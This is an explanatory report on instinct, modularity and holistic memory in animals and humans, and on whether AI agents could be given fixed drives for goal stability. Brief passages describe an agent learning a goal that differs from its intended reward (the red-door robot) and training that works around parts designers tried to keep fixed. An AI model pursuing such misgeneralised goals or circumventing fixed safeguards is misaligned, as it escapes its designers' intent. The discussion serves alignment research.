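# Does human-like intelligence need holistic, non-modular memory, and can AI be given separate instincts?

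## What instinct, module and holistic memory mean here

Animals do some things without having learned them, and learn to do many others. Psychologists, neuroscientists and AI researchers disagree about how instinct and learning combine in people. On the *integrated view*, human instincts and learned behaviour belong to one learning system, and nobody can cleanly separate them. On the *mixed view*, built-in instincts and a flexible learner are distinct parts that work together. Few authors hold either view in pure form, and much of the evidence comes from research on other questions, such as what babies will eat.

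Some AI researchers would like to build agents with fixed drives, something like artificial instincts, and let the rest of the agent change through learning. They want *goal stability*, which means that the agent keeps pursuing the same ends as it learns and as its circumstances change. Such a design may not be achievable if a human-like mind can only work when everything in it is mixed with everything else.

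### Bitter coffee and burning chilli

People recoil from bitter or burning food without learning to, yet many come to enjoy coffee and chilli. Both views have to explain this.

Steiner (1997), in *Taste-acceptance and taste-aversion reflected by behavioral manifestations in man and animals*, describes tests on babies three to ten hours old who had not yet been fed. They made the same faces as adults, and when given a bitter solution they shut their eyes, gaped and turned their heads. Babies born with severe malformations of the forebrain made these faces too, so Steiner concluded that the brainstem, the lowest part of the brain, controls them. The test rules out learning from food, but perhaps not learning in the womb. Forestell and Mennella (2017), in *The Relationship Between Infant Facial Expressions and Food Acceptance*, note that taste buds seem to work by the last three months of pregnancy.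 They also point out that the face is only part of the aversion, and that refusing to drink comes later. Newborns drink as much of a weak sugar solution with bitter urea in it as without, until they are about two weeks old.

Experience then changes the reaction. Some babies drink a formula with pre-digested milk proteins, often because they cannot tolerate cow's milk, and it tastes very bitter and sour. In a study that Forestell and Mennella review, infants of four to nine months ate bitter cereal. The share who gaped was 38% among breastfed infants, 25% among those on ordinary formula and zero among those on the bitter formula. Most infants in the other groups didn't gape either, so the zero is less striking than it sounds. The bitter-formula infants also ate more of the bitter cereal, but they ate more of the plain cereal too. *Experience-dependent changes in affective valence of taste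 in male mice* similarly reports that mice with long exposure to a bitter solution drank as much of it as of water, while the others avoided it. This shows indifference to the bitter taste, whereas coffee drinkers come to like it.

Chilli is a stranger case because the burn isn't a taste. Siebert, Lee and Prescott (2022) explain in *Chili pepper preference development and its impact on dietary intake* that capsaicin, the compound responsible, sets off a heat receptor that feeds a pain pathway. In one experiment they summarise, people who ate chilli still felt the burn but rated it lower, at 5.8 on average against 15.0 for people who did not. Rozin and Schiller (1980), in *The nature and acquisition of a preference for chili pepper by humans*, studied chilli eaters in Mexico and the United States and found that they come to like the sensation that puts other people off.

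This is easy to explain on the mixed view. The pain signal still arrives, but experience has taught a separate learner that it is harmless or that good things come with it. Rozin and Schiller suggest that part of the pleasure may come from knowing that the body's alarm is false. Steiner's remark that the facial reflex does not fade with age also fits this view, although the formula study suggests that a bitter diet can weaken the reflex.

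The integrated reading, which none of these researchers argues for, is roughly that by adulthood a person has a single response to coffee, shaped by their whole history of drinking it, rather than an innate dislike with a learned liking on top. The best support comes from *Genetic determinants of liking and intake of coffee and other bitter foods* (Cornelis and van Dam, 2021), which used genetic data from one British and two American cohorts. Liking for the taste of coffee was more closely associated with genes that affect how the body handles caffeine than with genes for bitter taste, which Cornelis and van Dam had expected to matter most for people who drink their coffee black. People with a gene variant linked to caffeine-induced anxiety were slightly more likely to report avoiding coffee because it tastes bitter, although the gene has no known role in taste. Cornelis and van Dam conclude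 that taste and drug effect become linked in a way that people find hard to separate.

However, that finding is about what people can tell apart in their own experience. The two influences could still work through separate mechanisms, and the researchers did trace them to different genes. Surveys of coffee drinkers can't settle which reading is right, because that would require finding the built-in signal and seeing whether it can change or disappear without disturbing the rest.

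### "Innate" means unlearned

The philosopher Peter Carruthers also uses bitter food and chilli as examples in *Innateness in Mind*, where he warns that it is a fallacy to treat "innate" as if it meant "unalterable". Some innate traits may last a lifetime unchanged, some are starting settings that experience can reset, and others are biases that a person can override with effort. How changeable a trait is has to be settled case by case.

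The word causes trouble because people pack several ideas into it. Carruthers summarises an argument by another philosopher, Paul Griffiths, who in 2002 distinguished three:

- the trait is *developmentally fixed*, meaning that it appears in much the same form across a wide range of environments;
- the trait is *typical of the species*;
- the trait is an *adaptation*, something that natural selection shaped for a purpose.

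The newborn's bitter face plausibly has all three properties, which makes it an easy but slightly misleading example, because traits often have some of these properties without the others. The belief that water is wet, for instance, is typical of the species but is not an adaptation. Griffiths thinks people treat the three properties as one because they imagine that each species has a hidden essence. He wants scientists to stop using "innate" and say which of the three they mean.

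Carruthers keeps the word "innate" but uses it to mean just "unlearned", as this report does from here on. Learning, in the broad sense he borrows from the philosopher Ritchie, is any process that extracts information from input according to some set of rules. This is how psychologists use "innate". Biologists tend to contrast it with "acquired", which is a wider category than "learned". *Innateness* gives the example of a scratch, which is acquired but not learned. The definition also counts some odd cases as innate, such as the belief that an impostor has replaced one's spouse, which brain damage can cause. Ritchie replies that such cases don't matter because nobody in the debate about innateness is arguing over them.

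A genetic influence on a liking does not make the liking innate. Siebert and colleagues cite a Finnish twin study in which genes explained between 18% and 58% of the variation in how much people like spicy food. If Cornelis and van Dam are right, genes can act on a liking through learning, as when a person whose body handles caffeine well drinks more coffee and so learns to enjoy the taste.

Research on development poses a harder problem for the definition. Blumberg, in *Development evolving*, describes newly hatched ducklings that approach their mother's call without any obvious experience of it. The psychologist Gilbert Gottlieb found that they did have relevant experience, because embryos make sounds inside the egg and those sounds shape their hearing. By altering what the embryos experienced, he could make hatchlings prefer the call of another species. On Ritchie's broad definition that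 looks like learning, so this textbook instinct would not count as innate. Another of Blumberg's examples is less clear. Rat pups normally flip over when released upside down in warm water. Pups whose mothers spent part of the pregnancy on the Space Shuttle often didn't try, and recovered after a week in Earth's gravity. The normal pups may have learned something from gravity in the womb, or they may merely have needed it, as a seed needs water, so the line between learned and unlearned is unclear here. This supports the integrated view only partly, because a behaviour could need experience to develop and still end up in a circuit of its own.

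### Instincts, drives and modules

An *instinct* is a behaviour, reaction or drive that an animal has without learning it, though learning may later change how it is expressed. Blumberg reproduces the biologist Patrick Bateson's list of eight meanings that scientists give the word, often without noticing when they switch between them. One is "served by a distinct module in the brain". The definition used here deliberately leaves that out, because including it would settle the dispute in favour of the mixed view before considering any evidence.

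A *drive* is a built-in signal that makes some states good or bad for an agent and so shapes what it learns to pursue. The baby's gape at a bad taste is a reaction, but the badness of the taste is a drive if it teaches the baby to turn away the next time it sees the same spoon. On the mixed view, human drives are mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, which some supporters of the view call the steering subsystem.

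In 1983, the philosopher Jerry Fodor gave nine typical features of a mental module, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* lists. They include speed, automatic operation, a fixed place in the brain and a restriction to one kind of input. Many evolutionary psychologists require much less. According to *Modularity in cognition*, a review of the debate, they mainly mean functional specialisation, meaning that a part of the mind does a particular job. Neither sense quite fits the question of whether engineers can give a machine separate instincts, because that depends on whether a part can be separated from the rest. In this report, a *module* is therefore a part of a mind or machine that does one job and that someone can change or remove with little effect on the rest.

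*Encapsulation*, one of Fodor's nine features, is a module's lack of access to most of the information in the rest of the system. The burn of chilli seems to be an example, because the sauce burns even when a diner knows it will do no damage. Encapsulation is a different property from removability. Even a part with no access to information in the rest of the mind could be impossible to remove, because the rest has come to depend on it.

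### Two kinds of holistic memory

People who call human memory holistic may mean either of two things.

They may mean *access*, in the sense that any stored item can bear on any judgement. Someone deciding whether to order the curry might draw on a bad night in 2019, a friend's allergy and a half-remembered article about ulcers, and no one can tell in advance which memory will be relevant. Fodor thought human reasoning in general works like this, so he did not count it as modular.

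Or they may mean *storage*: many items share the same physical store, so that changing one is likely to disturb others.

Neither kind implies the other. A library with a good catalogue gives access to every book, even though each book has its own place on the shelf. Conversely, a single artificial network trained to read X-rays and translate French might store both skills in the same connections without its French ever affecting how it reads an X-ray.

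The distinction between a single store and open access matters when interpreting evidence about the brain. Carruthers lists several distinct or partly distinct systems for storing information, including separate ones for past episodes, general knowledge, plans and physical skills. This counts against a single store but does little to rule out open access, because he also describes executive networks that take input from many other systems before a decision. "Holistic" also has uses that concern neither sense. In *Holistic Intelligence*, Thórisson and Nivel argue that attention and learning are involved in so much of a mind that engineers will struggle to build one out of ordinary software components. This claim is about architecture and could be true whatever one thinks about memory.

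### Weights, rewards and learned goals

Many current AI systems are neural networks. A neural network is a very large calculation, and its *weights* are the adjustable numbers, often billions of them, that determine its output for a given input. Training changes the weights a little at a time to improve the outputs. Whatever the network learns is stored in the weights, and it has no separate list of facts or goals unless its designers add one. This is why worries about shared storage arise so easily in AI.

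*Reward* is a number that scores how well an agent is doing. Reinforcement learning, a standard way of training agents, changes the network's weights so that actions that led to high reward become more likely. The program that computes the reward is usually outside the network, and engineers can leave it unchanged indefinitely.

The *reward signal* that engineers write does not determine the *learned goal*, which is what the agent steers towards after training. Suppose engineers reward a delivery robot for reaching the customer's door, and every door it meets in training happens to be red. The robot might learn to go to the customer, or it might learn to go to red doors. Both habits earn full reward, so training does not favour the right one, and the engineers cannot tell which the robot learned until a customer has a green door. Coffee is a loose human parallel, because the effect of caffeine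 provides the reward but people come to want the taste.

A drive in an animal is closest to a reward signal, so the same gap can open there.

### Three separate claims

The question of whether human-like intelligence rules out separate instincts in AI bundles together three claims:

- **The memory claim:** human-like intelligence needs holistic memory.
- **The human claim:** nobody can separate human instincts from what people learn.
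- **The AI claim:** therefore engineers cannot give an AI separable instincts.

A person can accept any one of these claims and reject the others. Suppose the memory claim is true in the access sense, so that good reasoning needs access to everything a person knows. A brainstem circuit that makes babies gape at quinine could still be separate from that knowledge, and then the human claim would be false. Or suppose the human claim is true, and instinct and learning become inseparable as people grow up. That would be a fact about human development, which an engineer doesn't have to copy, so the AI claim needs a further premise that nothing can have human-like intelligence without also having the human arrangement. The AI claim could also be true for reasons unrelated to people, for instance if training tends to make a network work around whatever part its designers tried to keep fixed.

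The memory claim conflicts most directly with separate instincts when it is about storage. If everything in a mind has to share one set of weights, a drive can't be stored anywhere else. But the claim is about memory, and a drive may not be a memory. It could be like the program that scores the delivery robot, which stores no memories.

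## The case that human behaviour comes from one integrated learning system

Anyone who wants to argue for the integrated view has to piece the case together from authors who don't all share it. The version below is a reconstruction:

1. Anything a person knows may bear on what they should believe next, and a new belief has to fit with everything else they believe.
2. Encapsulated modules can't form beliefs in this way, so human thinking must have open access to what the person knows.
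3. A general learning process builds most of the abilities that people use in thinking and acting, including many that look like instincts.
4. That process puts what it learns into one shared store, where changing one item disturbs others.
5. The drives and reactions that people are born with are in that store too.

Therefore nobody can separate human instincts from what people learn.

### Any fact may matter to any belief

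The first two premises come from Jerry Fodor. People blink when a friend jabs a finger towards their eye, even if they trust that friend. Fodor (1985), in *Precis of The Modularity of Mind*, uses this example to illustrate encapsulation, since the blink reflex has no access to the person's knowledge of the friend's character. A chess move, by contrast, depends on whether the player wants to win, how they assess the position, and what they think their opponent believes.

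Perception falls somewhere in between. The visual system makes inferences, but only from a limited stock of information. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because their arrowheads point in opposite directions, and they still look unequal after someone has measured them. Fodor thought this limit made biological sense, because an animal that sees what it expects or hopes to see is likely to be eaten.

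He argued that thinking can't work like this because it resembles science in two ways. First, forming beliefs is *isotropic*, meaning that anything a person knows could be relevant to anything else they are trying to work out. As he put it in 1983, "our botany constrains our astronomy", if only people can find the connection. In a real case that Carruthers gives, nineteenth-century physicists calculated that the Sun was too young for natural selection to have had enough time, and biologists had to take the problem seriously.

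Forming beliefs is also *Quinean*, after the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, which means that the support for a belief depends on the whole body of beliefs around it. For example, people prefer simple theories, and simplicity belongs to a whole set of beliefs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor* quotes Fodor's example of learning that there will be no wind tomorrow. This complicates things for somebody who plans to sail to Chicago but not for somebody who plans to drive, so nobody can examine the belief alone and tell how much it complicates things.

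The argument against modules is that forming beliefs requires access to everything a person knows, which an encapsulated system lacks. For Fodor, encapsulation is more or less what makes something a module, so whatever forms beliefs is not a module.

Ordinary thought, like science, can draw on seemingly unrelated knowledge. Someone at a bus stop might decide in a second that the bus isn't coming because they have seen a football score and know that crowds block the high street after a home win. This example counters the objection that science is a poor model for ordinary thought because testing a theory can take decades and thousands of people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fodor's argument only requires thinking to be fairly global, which is hard to deny. The first two premises therefore look sound, provided they are about access and use "module" in Fodor's sense.

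### Fodor believed in a fixed human nature

Fodor was an extreme *nativist*, someone who thinks that much of the mind is innate, and he did not intend any of this as an argument against instincts. Rey's (2018) memoir of Fodor lists "mad dog nativism" among his main positions. In 1975 Fodor argued that people have innate concepts for nearly everything they can name with a single word. He reasoned that learning a concept means testing a guess about what it applies to. A child could learn "bachelor" by guessing that it applies to unmarried men, but a child who guesses that "red" applies to red things must already have the concept of red. Fodor later suggested that perhaps only the mechanisms for acquiring concepts are innate.

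He also disliked the idea that everything in the mind influences everything else. In the *Precis* he says that he hates relativism, because he thinks it overlooks "the fixed structure of human nature", and that if there are modules then "not everything is plastic". He describes a mind in which fast, encapsulated and largely innate systems supply information to a slow, holistic thinking process. This is closer to the mixed view than to the integrated one, although he was writing about perception and language, not drives.

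### The frame problem

Open access creates a practical difficulty. If anything might be relevant, a thinker has to find what *is* relevant without checking everything.

AI researchers ran into a version of this early on, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes called the *frame problem*. As *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025) recounts, they wanted an efficient way to handle the facts that an action leaves unchanged. Programmers who wrote a robot's knowledge as logical statements had to tell it separately that moving a cup doesn't change the date, the price of tea, or countless other facts.

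The philosopher Daniel Dennett illustrated the problem with a story about a robot that has to fetch its spare battery from a room with a bomb in it. The robot knows that the battery and the bomb are on the same wagon, but it pulls the wagon out without realising that the bomb will come too. Its designers build a second robot that deduces all the consequences of its actions. When the bomb goes off, this robot has just proved that pulling the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. They build a third that can tell relevant consequences from irrelevant ones, and it sits outside the room listing the thousands it has decided to ignore.

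Fodor saw a much more general problem here, which he called "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking" (quoted in *Machines of Meaning*, 2024). He became pessimistic about explaining thought at all, and in 2000 he called it a mystery how a mechanical process could draw on everything a person believes and still finish in time.

If Fodor were right about this, the integrated view would be in an awkward position, since it needs a holistic learner that a brain can actually run. Ludwig and Schneider (2008), in *Fodor's Challenge to the Classical Computational Theory of Mind*, argue that his pessimism rests partly on a mistake. They separate two problems:

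- The *globality problem* comes from the Quinean property. A computer works on the form of its symbols, and the form of a symbol stays the same wherever it appears. How much a belief simplifies or complicates a plan, on the other hand, varies from plan to plan. Fodor concluded that computation can't be sensitive to simplicity.
- The *relevance problem* comes from isotropy. It is the problem of finding the right fact in time.

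Ludwig and Schneider use one of Fodor's own examples to reject the globality argument. Adding the sentence "John loves Mary" to a text always adds three words, but whether the total is then odd or even depends on how many words were already there. In the same way, the belief that there will be no wind can make the same contribution to different plans but have different results. They think the relevance problem is a real puzzle for further research, but they see no proof that a computer can't solve it. Current language models are evidence for this view, because they regularly combine facts from distant fields without going through a list of everything they know.

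### The reply from massive modularity

The evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby drew the opposite lesson from the frame problem. They argued that nobody could build a purely general problem solver, because it would have too many possibilities to consider, and concluded that the mind must consist of many specialised systems. This is *massive modularity*, the claim that the whole mind is modular, including the parts that reason and make decisions. In *Moderately Massive Modularity*, Carruthers places Fodor at one extreme of opinion, with modules only at the edges of the mind, for jobs such as vision, language and movement control.

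Cosmides and Tooby also argue from natural selection. Our ancestors repeatedly faced the same problems, such as finding food and mates. Specialised systems solve such problems faster and more reliably than general ones, so selection would have favoured minds with many of them. Carruthers adds that complex organisms evolve bit by bit, which is possible only if selection can change one part without upsetting the rest.

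Carruthers answers Fodor's argument that encapsulated systems can't form beliefs by dropping the strict requirement of encapsulation. His modules can draw on some outside information, but not all of it. Elsewhere, he complains that many philosophers are "strangely fixated" on Fodor's definition, which Fodor designed for systems such as vision and touch. Carruthers is entitled to use the word "module" differently, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia points out, this only shows that thinking might be modular in a sense that Fodor wasn't denying.

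Supporters of the integrated view can also answer the positive arguments for modularity, mostly with objections collected in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The philosopher Richard Samuels doubts that a large set of specialised devices would beat a few general ones with access to a library of specialised programs. His proposal doesn't require the library to be innate, so learning could fill it. Carruthers argues that a mind with unrestricted access to information could never finish its computations, but Samuels replies that a system can have access to everything without using all of it each time.

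The argument from bit-by-bit evolution has a different weakness: selection can't always change one trait at a time. An animal's number of lungs, for example, depends on the same developmental processes as its left-right symmetry. Similar constraints seem to stop evolution from enlarging one brain area independently of the others.

The less direct evidence leans towards general mechanisms. People who do well on one kind of reasoning task tend to do well on others. Reasoning about social exchange, such as spotting who has cheated on a deal, is often proposed as a module, yet people who have trouble with it also have other social difficulties. Carruthers can explain the correlation between abilities because he allows modules to share parts. But the more parts they share, the less likely it seems that any of them could be removed separately.

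The integrated view holds up fairly well in this exchange. However, the mixed view does not depend on massive modularity, which is a much stronger claim. Someone could reject every proposed module for reasoning and still believe in a separate circuit for hunger.

### One learning process for many abilities

If evolution didn't build specialised reasoning systems, adults' skill at so many different things needs another explanation. In *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, a 2015 essay on the forum LessWrong, Jacob Cannell contrasts the "evolved modularity" of Cosmides and Tooby with the hypothesis that the brain is a *universal learning machine*. On this hypothesis, general-purpose learning produces all the significant procedures of adult thought, while genes supply the machinery for learning and reward, a rough layout for the brain, and a small library of simple circuits.

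Part of his argument is that the human genome cannot hold enough information to specify every connection in the brain. Genes can specify each connection in an animal with a thousand neurons or fewer, and the human genome has hardly any more room for instructions than that animal's. But the first visual area of the human cortex alone contains about 200 million neurons. So genes can only lay down a repeating pattern, and experience has to fill in the rest.

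His main experimental evidence is a study from 2000 in which researchers rerouted the nerves from ferrets' eyes to the part of the cortex that normally handles sound. That area developed features typical of visual cortex and began to process vision, though less well than normal visual cortex does. He also points to blind people who navigate by echoes, mainly using cortex that would otherwise serve vision.

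A reader objected in the comments that specialised regions turn up in the same places in almost everyone, that damage to one of them can cause a very specific disability, such as face blindness, and that many newborn mammals can do complicated things straight away. Cannell replied that damage to hardware also damages whatever software is running on it, so specific disabilities fit both theories, which seems right. He conceded more about newborns, saying that small, short-lived animals have less to gain from learning and rely more on innate circuits, many of them in the brainstem and other old parts of the brain. He considers the rewiring and echolocation evidence decisive "at least for the cortex", so it doesn't cover the newborn's reaction to bitterness, which Steiner traced to the brainstem.

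In *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018), the psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues that people learn from their culture some of the abilities that psychologists had taken for instincts, including imitation, language and working out what others are thinking. For example, she proposes that babies learn to connect the sight of a movement with the feeling of making it, partly because adults copy them.

She uses reading as her model. Literate adults read automatically, they have a patch of cortex that specialises in written words, and brain damage can take away their reading while leaving their speech intact. Yet writing is only a few thousand years old, far too recent for natural selection to have built a reading system. If culture can produce an ability that looks so much like an evolved module, then that resemblance is poor evidence that an ability is innate.

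Cannell and Heyes make a decent case that general learning builds many things that look like instincts. But the reading example also counts against the integrated view. Brain damage can remove the ability to read with little effect on other abilities, so reading is a module in the sense that matters here, even though people learn it. Two abilities can therefore come from the same learning process and still be separable afterwards. Heyes does believe that genes give babies a sociable temperament, a tendency to attend to faces and voices, and unusually powerful general learning.

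### How a shared store mixes things up

Shared storage would make learned things hard to separate, and a tiny artificial memory is enough to show why. A *linear associative memory* represents each input as a list of numbers called a *key*. To produce a response, it multiplies each number in the key by a weight and adds up the results.

Suppose a memory has two weights, −5 and −2.5, and its response is a score for how much a person likes a food. The key for coffee is (1, 0), so the score for coffee is 1 × −5 + 0 × −2.5 = −5. The key for dark chocolate is (0.6, 0.8), so its score is 0.6 × −5 + 0.8 × −2.5, also −5. Now the person learns to like coffee, and the score for coffee rises to 3. A standard learning rule changes each weight in proportion to the number in the same position in the key, so the first weight goes from −5 to 3 and the second stays the same.

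| Food | Key | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | (1, 0) | −5 | 3 |
| Dark chocolate | (0.6, 0.8) | −5 | −0.2 |
| Raw onion | (0, 1) | −2.5 | −2.5 |

The person has learned nothing about chocolate, but its score has gone up by 4.8, which is 0.6 times the change for coffee. In general, changing the response to coffee by *d* changes the response to chocolate by 0.6*d*. The 0.6 is the overlap between the two keys, calculated by multiplying them position by position and adding the results (1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8). The keys for coffee and onion are at right angles, so their overlap is zero and learning about one doesn't change the response to the other.

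This kind of interference is a nuisance if the chocolate score was already right, but it is also useful, because someone who has come to like one bitter food may well like another. A shared store applies past experience to a new case without any search, which is probably the best reason to think that open access and shared storage go together. Fodor made a similar connection when he said that if any process can use any information, the brain tissue involved will probably lack specialised divisions.

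But the connection is loose, because overlap between keys captures similarity, and relevant things are often not similar. A football score can be relevant to a late bus, for example, but the two are so different that a person has to connect them by reasoning.

The example also shows that separation is still possible in a shared store. An engineer can undo the damage by lowering the second weight from −2.5 to −8.5, which returns chocolate to −5 and leaves coffee at 3. But onion then falls to −8.5 as well, because a memory with only two weights can't hold three independent scores. A bigger memory has room for more keys at right angles to one another, so someone could change one response without affecting many others. How badly items interfere therefore depends on how much their keys overlap and how much spare room the memory has. Researchers have to measure the interference in actual brains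 and language models, because they can't infer it from the shared store alone.

### From shared knowledge to shared drives

Even if all of a person's learned likes and dislikes share one store, the drives that shaped them could be somewhere else. This is the weakest point in the argument.

A drive outside the memory would explain the coffee example equally well. If a fixed circuit always scores coffee at −5 and a separate learned score rises to 8, the total is 3, the same as in the table, and the person orders the same drink. The two designs would produce different behaviour only if something erased the learned score. The old dislike would then return at full strength with the fixed circuit, but not with the shared memory, because learning had overwritten it.

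Fodor's premises are about how people form beliefs, so they can't settle which of these arrangements is correct. A hungry person may need to use everything they know to work out where to find dinner, but they can feel hungry without using any of that knowledge.

Cannell comes closest to supplying the missing step. He suggests that infants start with a very simple way of valuing tastes, which the brain then refines using feedback from digestion and from general mood and health. He gives coffee and beer as examples. If that is right, learning changes the built-in value itself, and adults may no longer have the original. But in his account this learning depends on feedback from the body, which is a drive in the sense used here, and he counts the reward machinery among the few things that are innate. A defender of the integrated view could reply that each of these signals is revised in light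 of the others, so none of them is fixed. That is possible, but the defender would still have to explain why nearly everyone goes on finding hunger and suffocation unpleasant, whatever they have learned.

Pain may be the integrated view's best example of a drive that knowledge can affect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that many philosophers have considered pain non-modular, because expectations seem to change how much something hurts and placebos can relieve it. Others find this evidence inconclusive. They cite the thermal grill illusion, in which harmless warm and cool bars side by side produce a burning pain, as evidence that pain doesn't depend on what a person judges to be happening. The encyclopedia treats the question as open. Even if the sceptics about modular pain are right, that would show only that pain isn't encapsulated, or closed off from what people know, not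 that it can't be separated from that knowledge. An expectation could strengthen or weaken a pain signal even if the two were stored separately.

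## The case that built-in instincts and learning are distinct parts of one animal

When a greylag goose sees an egg outside its nest, it stretches its neck over the egg and rolls it back with the underside of its beak. If someone takes the egg away partway through, the goose still draws its head back to the nest as if the egg were there. Konrad Lorenz and Nikolaas Tinbergen described the behaviour in *Taxis and instinctive behaviour pattern in egg-rolling by the Greylag goose* (1938). They were founders of *ethology*, the study of how animals behave in natural conditions.

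Geese can learn, and this goose can presumably see that the egg has gone, but neither ability changes the movement once it has begun. The movement looks like a fixed routine that exists alongside flexible learning, as the mixed view predicts.

Lorenz built a general theory on cases like this. As Brigandt (2005) explains in *The instinct concept of the early Konrad Lorenz*, Lorenz held that instincts are rigid, that experience never modifies them, and that flexible behaviour does not evolve from them. This contradicted nearly everything other scientists believed about instinct. He pictured an instinct as a tank of water in which pressure builds up, with a valve that opens when the animal meets the right sight or sound. He accepted that animals learn, but thought that what they learn is how to find whatever opens the valve.

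Like reading, though, a fixed routine may be learned. Blumberg quotes the biologist J. P. Hailman, who pointed out in 1969 that people brake a car or swing a baseball bat in a stereotyped way, though they had to learn both actions. A batter may even finish the swing after missing the ball. The goose's persistence shows a kind of encapsulation, because the movement continues regardless of what the goose can see, but it doesn't show whether the movement is innate or learned.

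### The critique from development

In 1953 the American psychologist Daniel Lehrman attacked Lorenz's theory on this point. Dhein's *In Defense of Instinct Concepts* highlights two of his arguments. The first is that scientists who call a behaviour instinctive tend to stop asking how it develops. Lorenz's sharp line between instinct and learning implied that some behaviours develop without any input from the environment. Lehrman thought this very unlikely, because an organism interacts with its surroundings at every stage of growth and enters each stage slightly changed by the one before. The second argument, like Griffiths's later complaint about "innate", is that the word "instinct" encourages bad inferences. Someone who finds that a behaviour develops the same way everywhere may assume that it also works like Lorenz's water tank.

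At a meeting in Paris in 1954, Lorenz replied with the example of flies that had developed without a head and still made the movements of cleaning their eyes. Lehrman's side answered that observing a well-organised behaviour isn't enough to know what its development depended on. Tinbergen came to agree with them, but Lorenz never gave up his distinction between instinct and learning.

Later research counted against some of Lorenz's own examples. He had claimed that birds scratch their heads by reaching a leg over the wing because they inherited the movement from four-legged ancestors. Blumberg reports that small, young birds usually reach under the wing, and that some adults reach over it when perching and under it when flying. The observers suggested that balance and posture determine which way a bird scratches.

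Jerboas are desert rodents that hop on very long hind legs. Their newborns have ordinary proportions and crawl like other newborn rodents, and their gait changes as their hind legs grow. A dog called Faith, born with useless forelegs, learned to walk upright, although evolution can't have prepared a gait for a body like hers. Blumberg uses her case to answer a possible objection that genes merely time the jerboa's leg growth and change in gait to coincide.

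These cases suggest that animals work out some "instinctive" movements using whatever body they have. They are weaker evidence about drives. Faith had to learn a new way of moving around, but nothing suggests that she had to learn to want to go anywhere. Blumberg also cites research that found that even the appetite for water is learned, which is a more serious problem for the mixed view. How serious depends largely on what "appetite" means. An animal might feel bad when it is short of water without having learned to, and then learn that drinking helps. The drive would then be innate and only its target learned.

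### A question about the present, not the past

Dhein defends the concept of instinct by limiting where Lehrman's arguments apply. The complaint about development affects only research into development, which Tinbergen distinguished from the study of a behaviour's immediate physical causes, its survival value and its evolutionary history. Researchers can study how an adult toad's nerves make its tongue flick without knowing how those nerves grew. The complaint about bad inferences affects only people who treat the inference as certain. A scientist who finds that a behaviour has one instinct-like property can reasonably guess that it has others, as long as they test the guess.

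One of Dhein's examples is the desert ant, which wanders in search of food and then walks straight home. It measures how far it has walked in two ways, by its steps and by how fast the ground seems to move past its eyes. In 2018 Harald Wolf and colleagues made the two measures disagree, and the ants often settled on a compromise. To explain this, the researchers adapted Lorenz's water tank into a model with two tanks, which fill as the ant walks out and drain as it walks back. When one runs dry, the ant starts to search for its nest. The water stands for memory, so in the model a memory of this particular trip triggers a ready-made search.

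In 1918 the American psychologist Wallace Craig proposed a theory of instinct and learning that is close to the mixed view. It divides behaviour into two phases. First an appetite or aversion makes an animal restless, and it tries things, learning as it goes, until it reaches or escapes a particular stimulus. Then a fixed reaction such as eating follows, and the animal rests. Edward Tolman, known for his experiments with rats in mazes, built on the first phase, in which instinct supplies the motive for learning, while Lorenz built on the second.

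Dhein defends the word "instinct" by dropping development from its definition. The definition keeps properties such as running automatically once triggered, and by that standard a well-practised baseball swing might count as an instinct. So the defence doesn't show that any behaviour is unlearned. It gives the mixed view more limited support, by separating how an adult's brain works now from how it developed.

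### A learner and its teacher

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, has proposed a modern theory related to Craig's. The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone describes Byrnes's theory in the magazine Asterisk.

Byrnes divides the brain into a *learning subsystem* and a *steering subsystem*. The learning subsystem consists mainly of the cortex, hippocampus, striatum and cerebellum, and makes up more than 90% of the human brain by volume. It produces little of use at birth, much like an artificial network with random weights, and acquires its content from experience. The steering subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem, and evolution has largely fixed its rules. It runs reactions that an animal needs before it has had time to learn, and sends the signals that train the learning subsystem.

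These signals would explain why similar learning machinery leads squirrels to bury nuts and people to worry about their reputations. A squirrel's steering subsystem might reward it for attending to acorns, and a human baby's might reward it for attending to faces and voices. The rewards can't just be for surviving or having offspring, because an animal that relied on that feedback would die before it could learn from it. They also have to be for useful steps along the way, such as play and exploration.

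Byrnes also argues that the two parts must be separate. Mice run from an expanding dark shape overhead, which may be a swooping bird. The mouse's genes can't connect this reaction to its visual cortex, because the cortex learns what it represents, and the cells that come to represent a bird could be anywhere in it. A built-in reaction therefore needs a built-in detector. Mammals do have a second visual system in the brainstem, the superior colliculus, which is mostly innate and can respond to movement, faces and threats before the cortex has finished processing the scene.

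This argument against the integrated view relies on one of that view's own premises. The more the cortex learns from scratch, the harder it is for genes to put a drive there. Cannell's universal learning machine could serve as Byrnes's learning subsystem with hardly any changes. But the argument applies only to reactions whose triggers genes can specify in advance. It leaves open how a fixed circuit could respond to something like professional status, which people have to learn about.

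Some experiments fit the theory. Marblestone cites work from Catherine Dulac's Harvard laboratory, which found circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and drive the animal to seek company. Fruit flies have about twenty kinds of neuron that release dopamine, a chemical involved in reward learning, and each kind sends signals to a different part of the fly's learning centre. These signals look more like specialised teaching signals than a single general reward.

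In songbirds, the division between instinct and learning is less clean. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and then practises, and its dopamine neurons respond according to whether each note comes closer to the remembered version. When the bird sings to a potential mate, the same circuits suppress the error signals. The urge to copy seems innate, but the reward depends on a memory, so the instinctive part needs information from the learning part. Marblestone concedes that the theory is "far from validated in its details".

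### Counting the kinds of neuron

If one part of the brain holds a long list of special-purpose instructions and another runs a few general methods, the two parts should look different at the level of cells. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (2026), a review of recent atlases of the mouse brain, argues that they do. Researchers made these atlases by recording which genes were active in individual cells, sometimes millions of them, and grouping cells with similar gene activity into types.

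They found thousands of types, in an unexpected pattern. The cortex and cerebellum have the most neurons, but their different areas repeat largely the same types with modest variations, as do those of the striatum and hippocampus. But most of the small regions within the hypothalamus and brainstem have distinctive types. The number of types rises steeply with the number of neurons in the hypothalamus and brainstem, but hardly rises in the learning regions.

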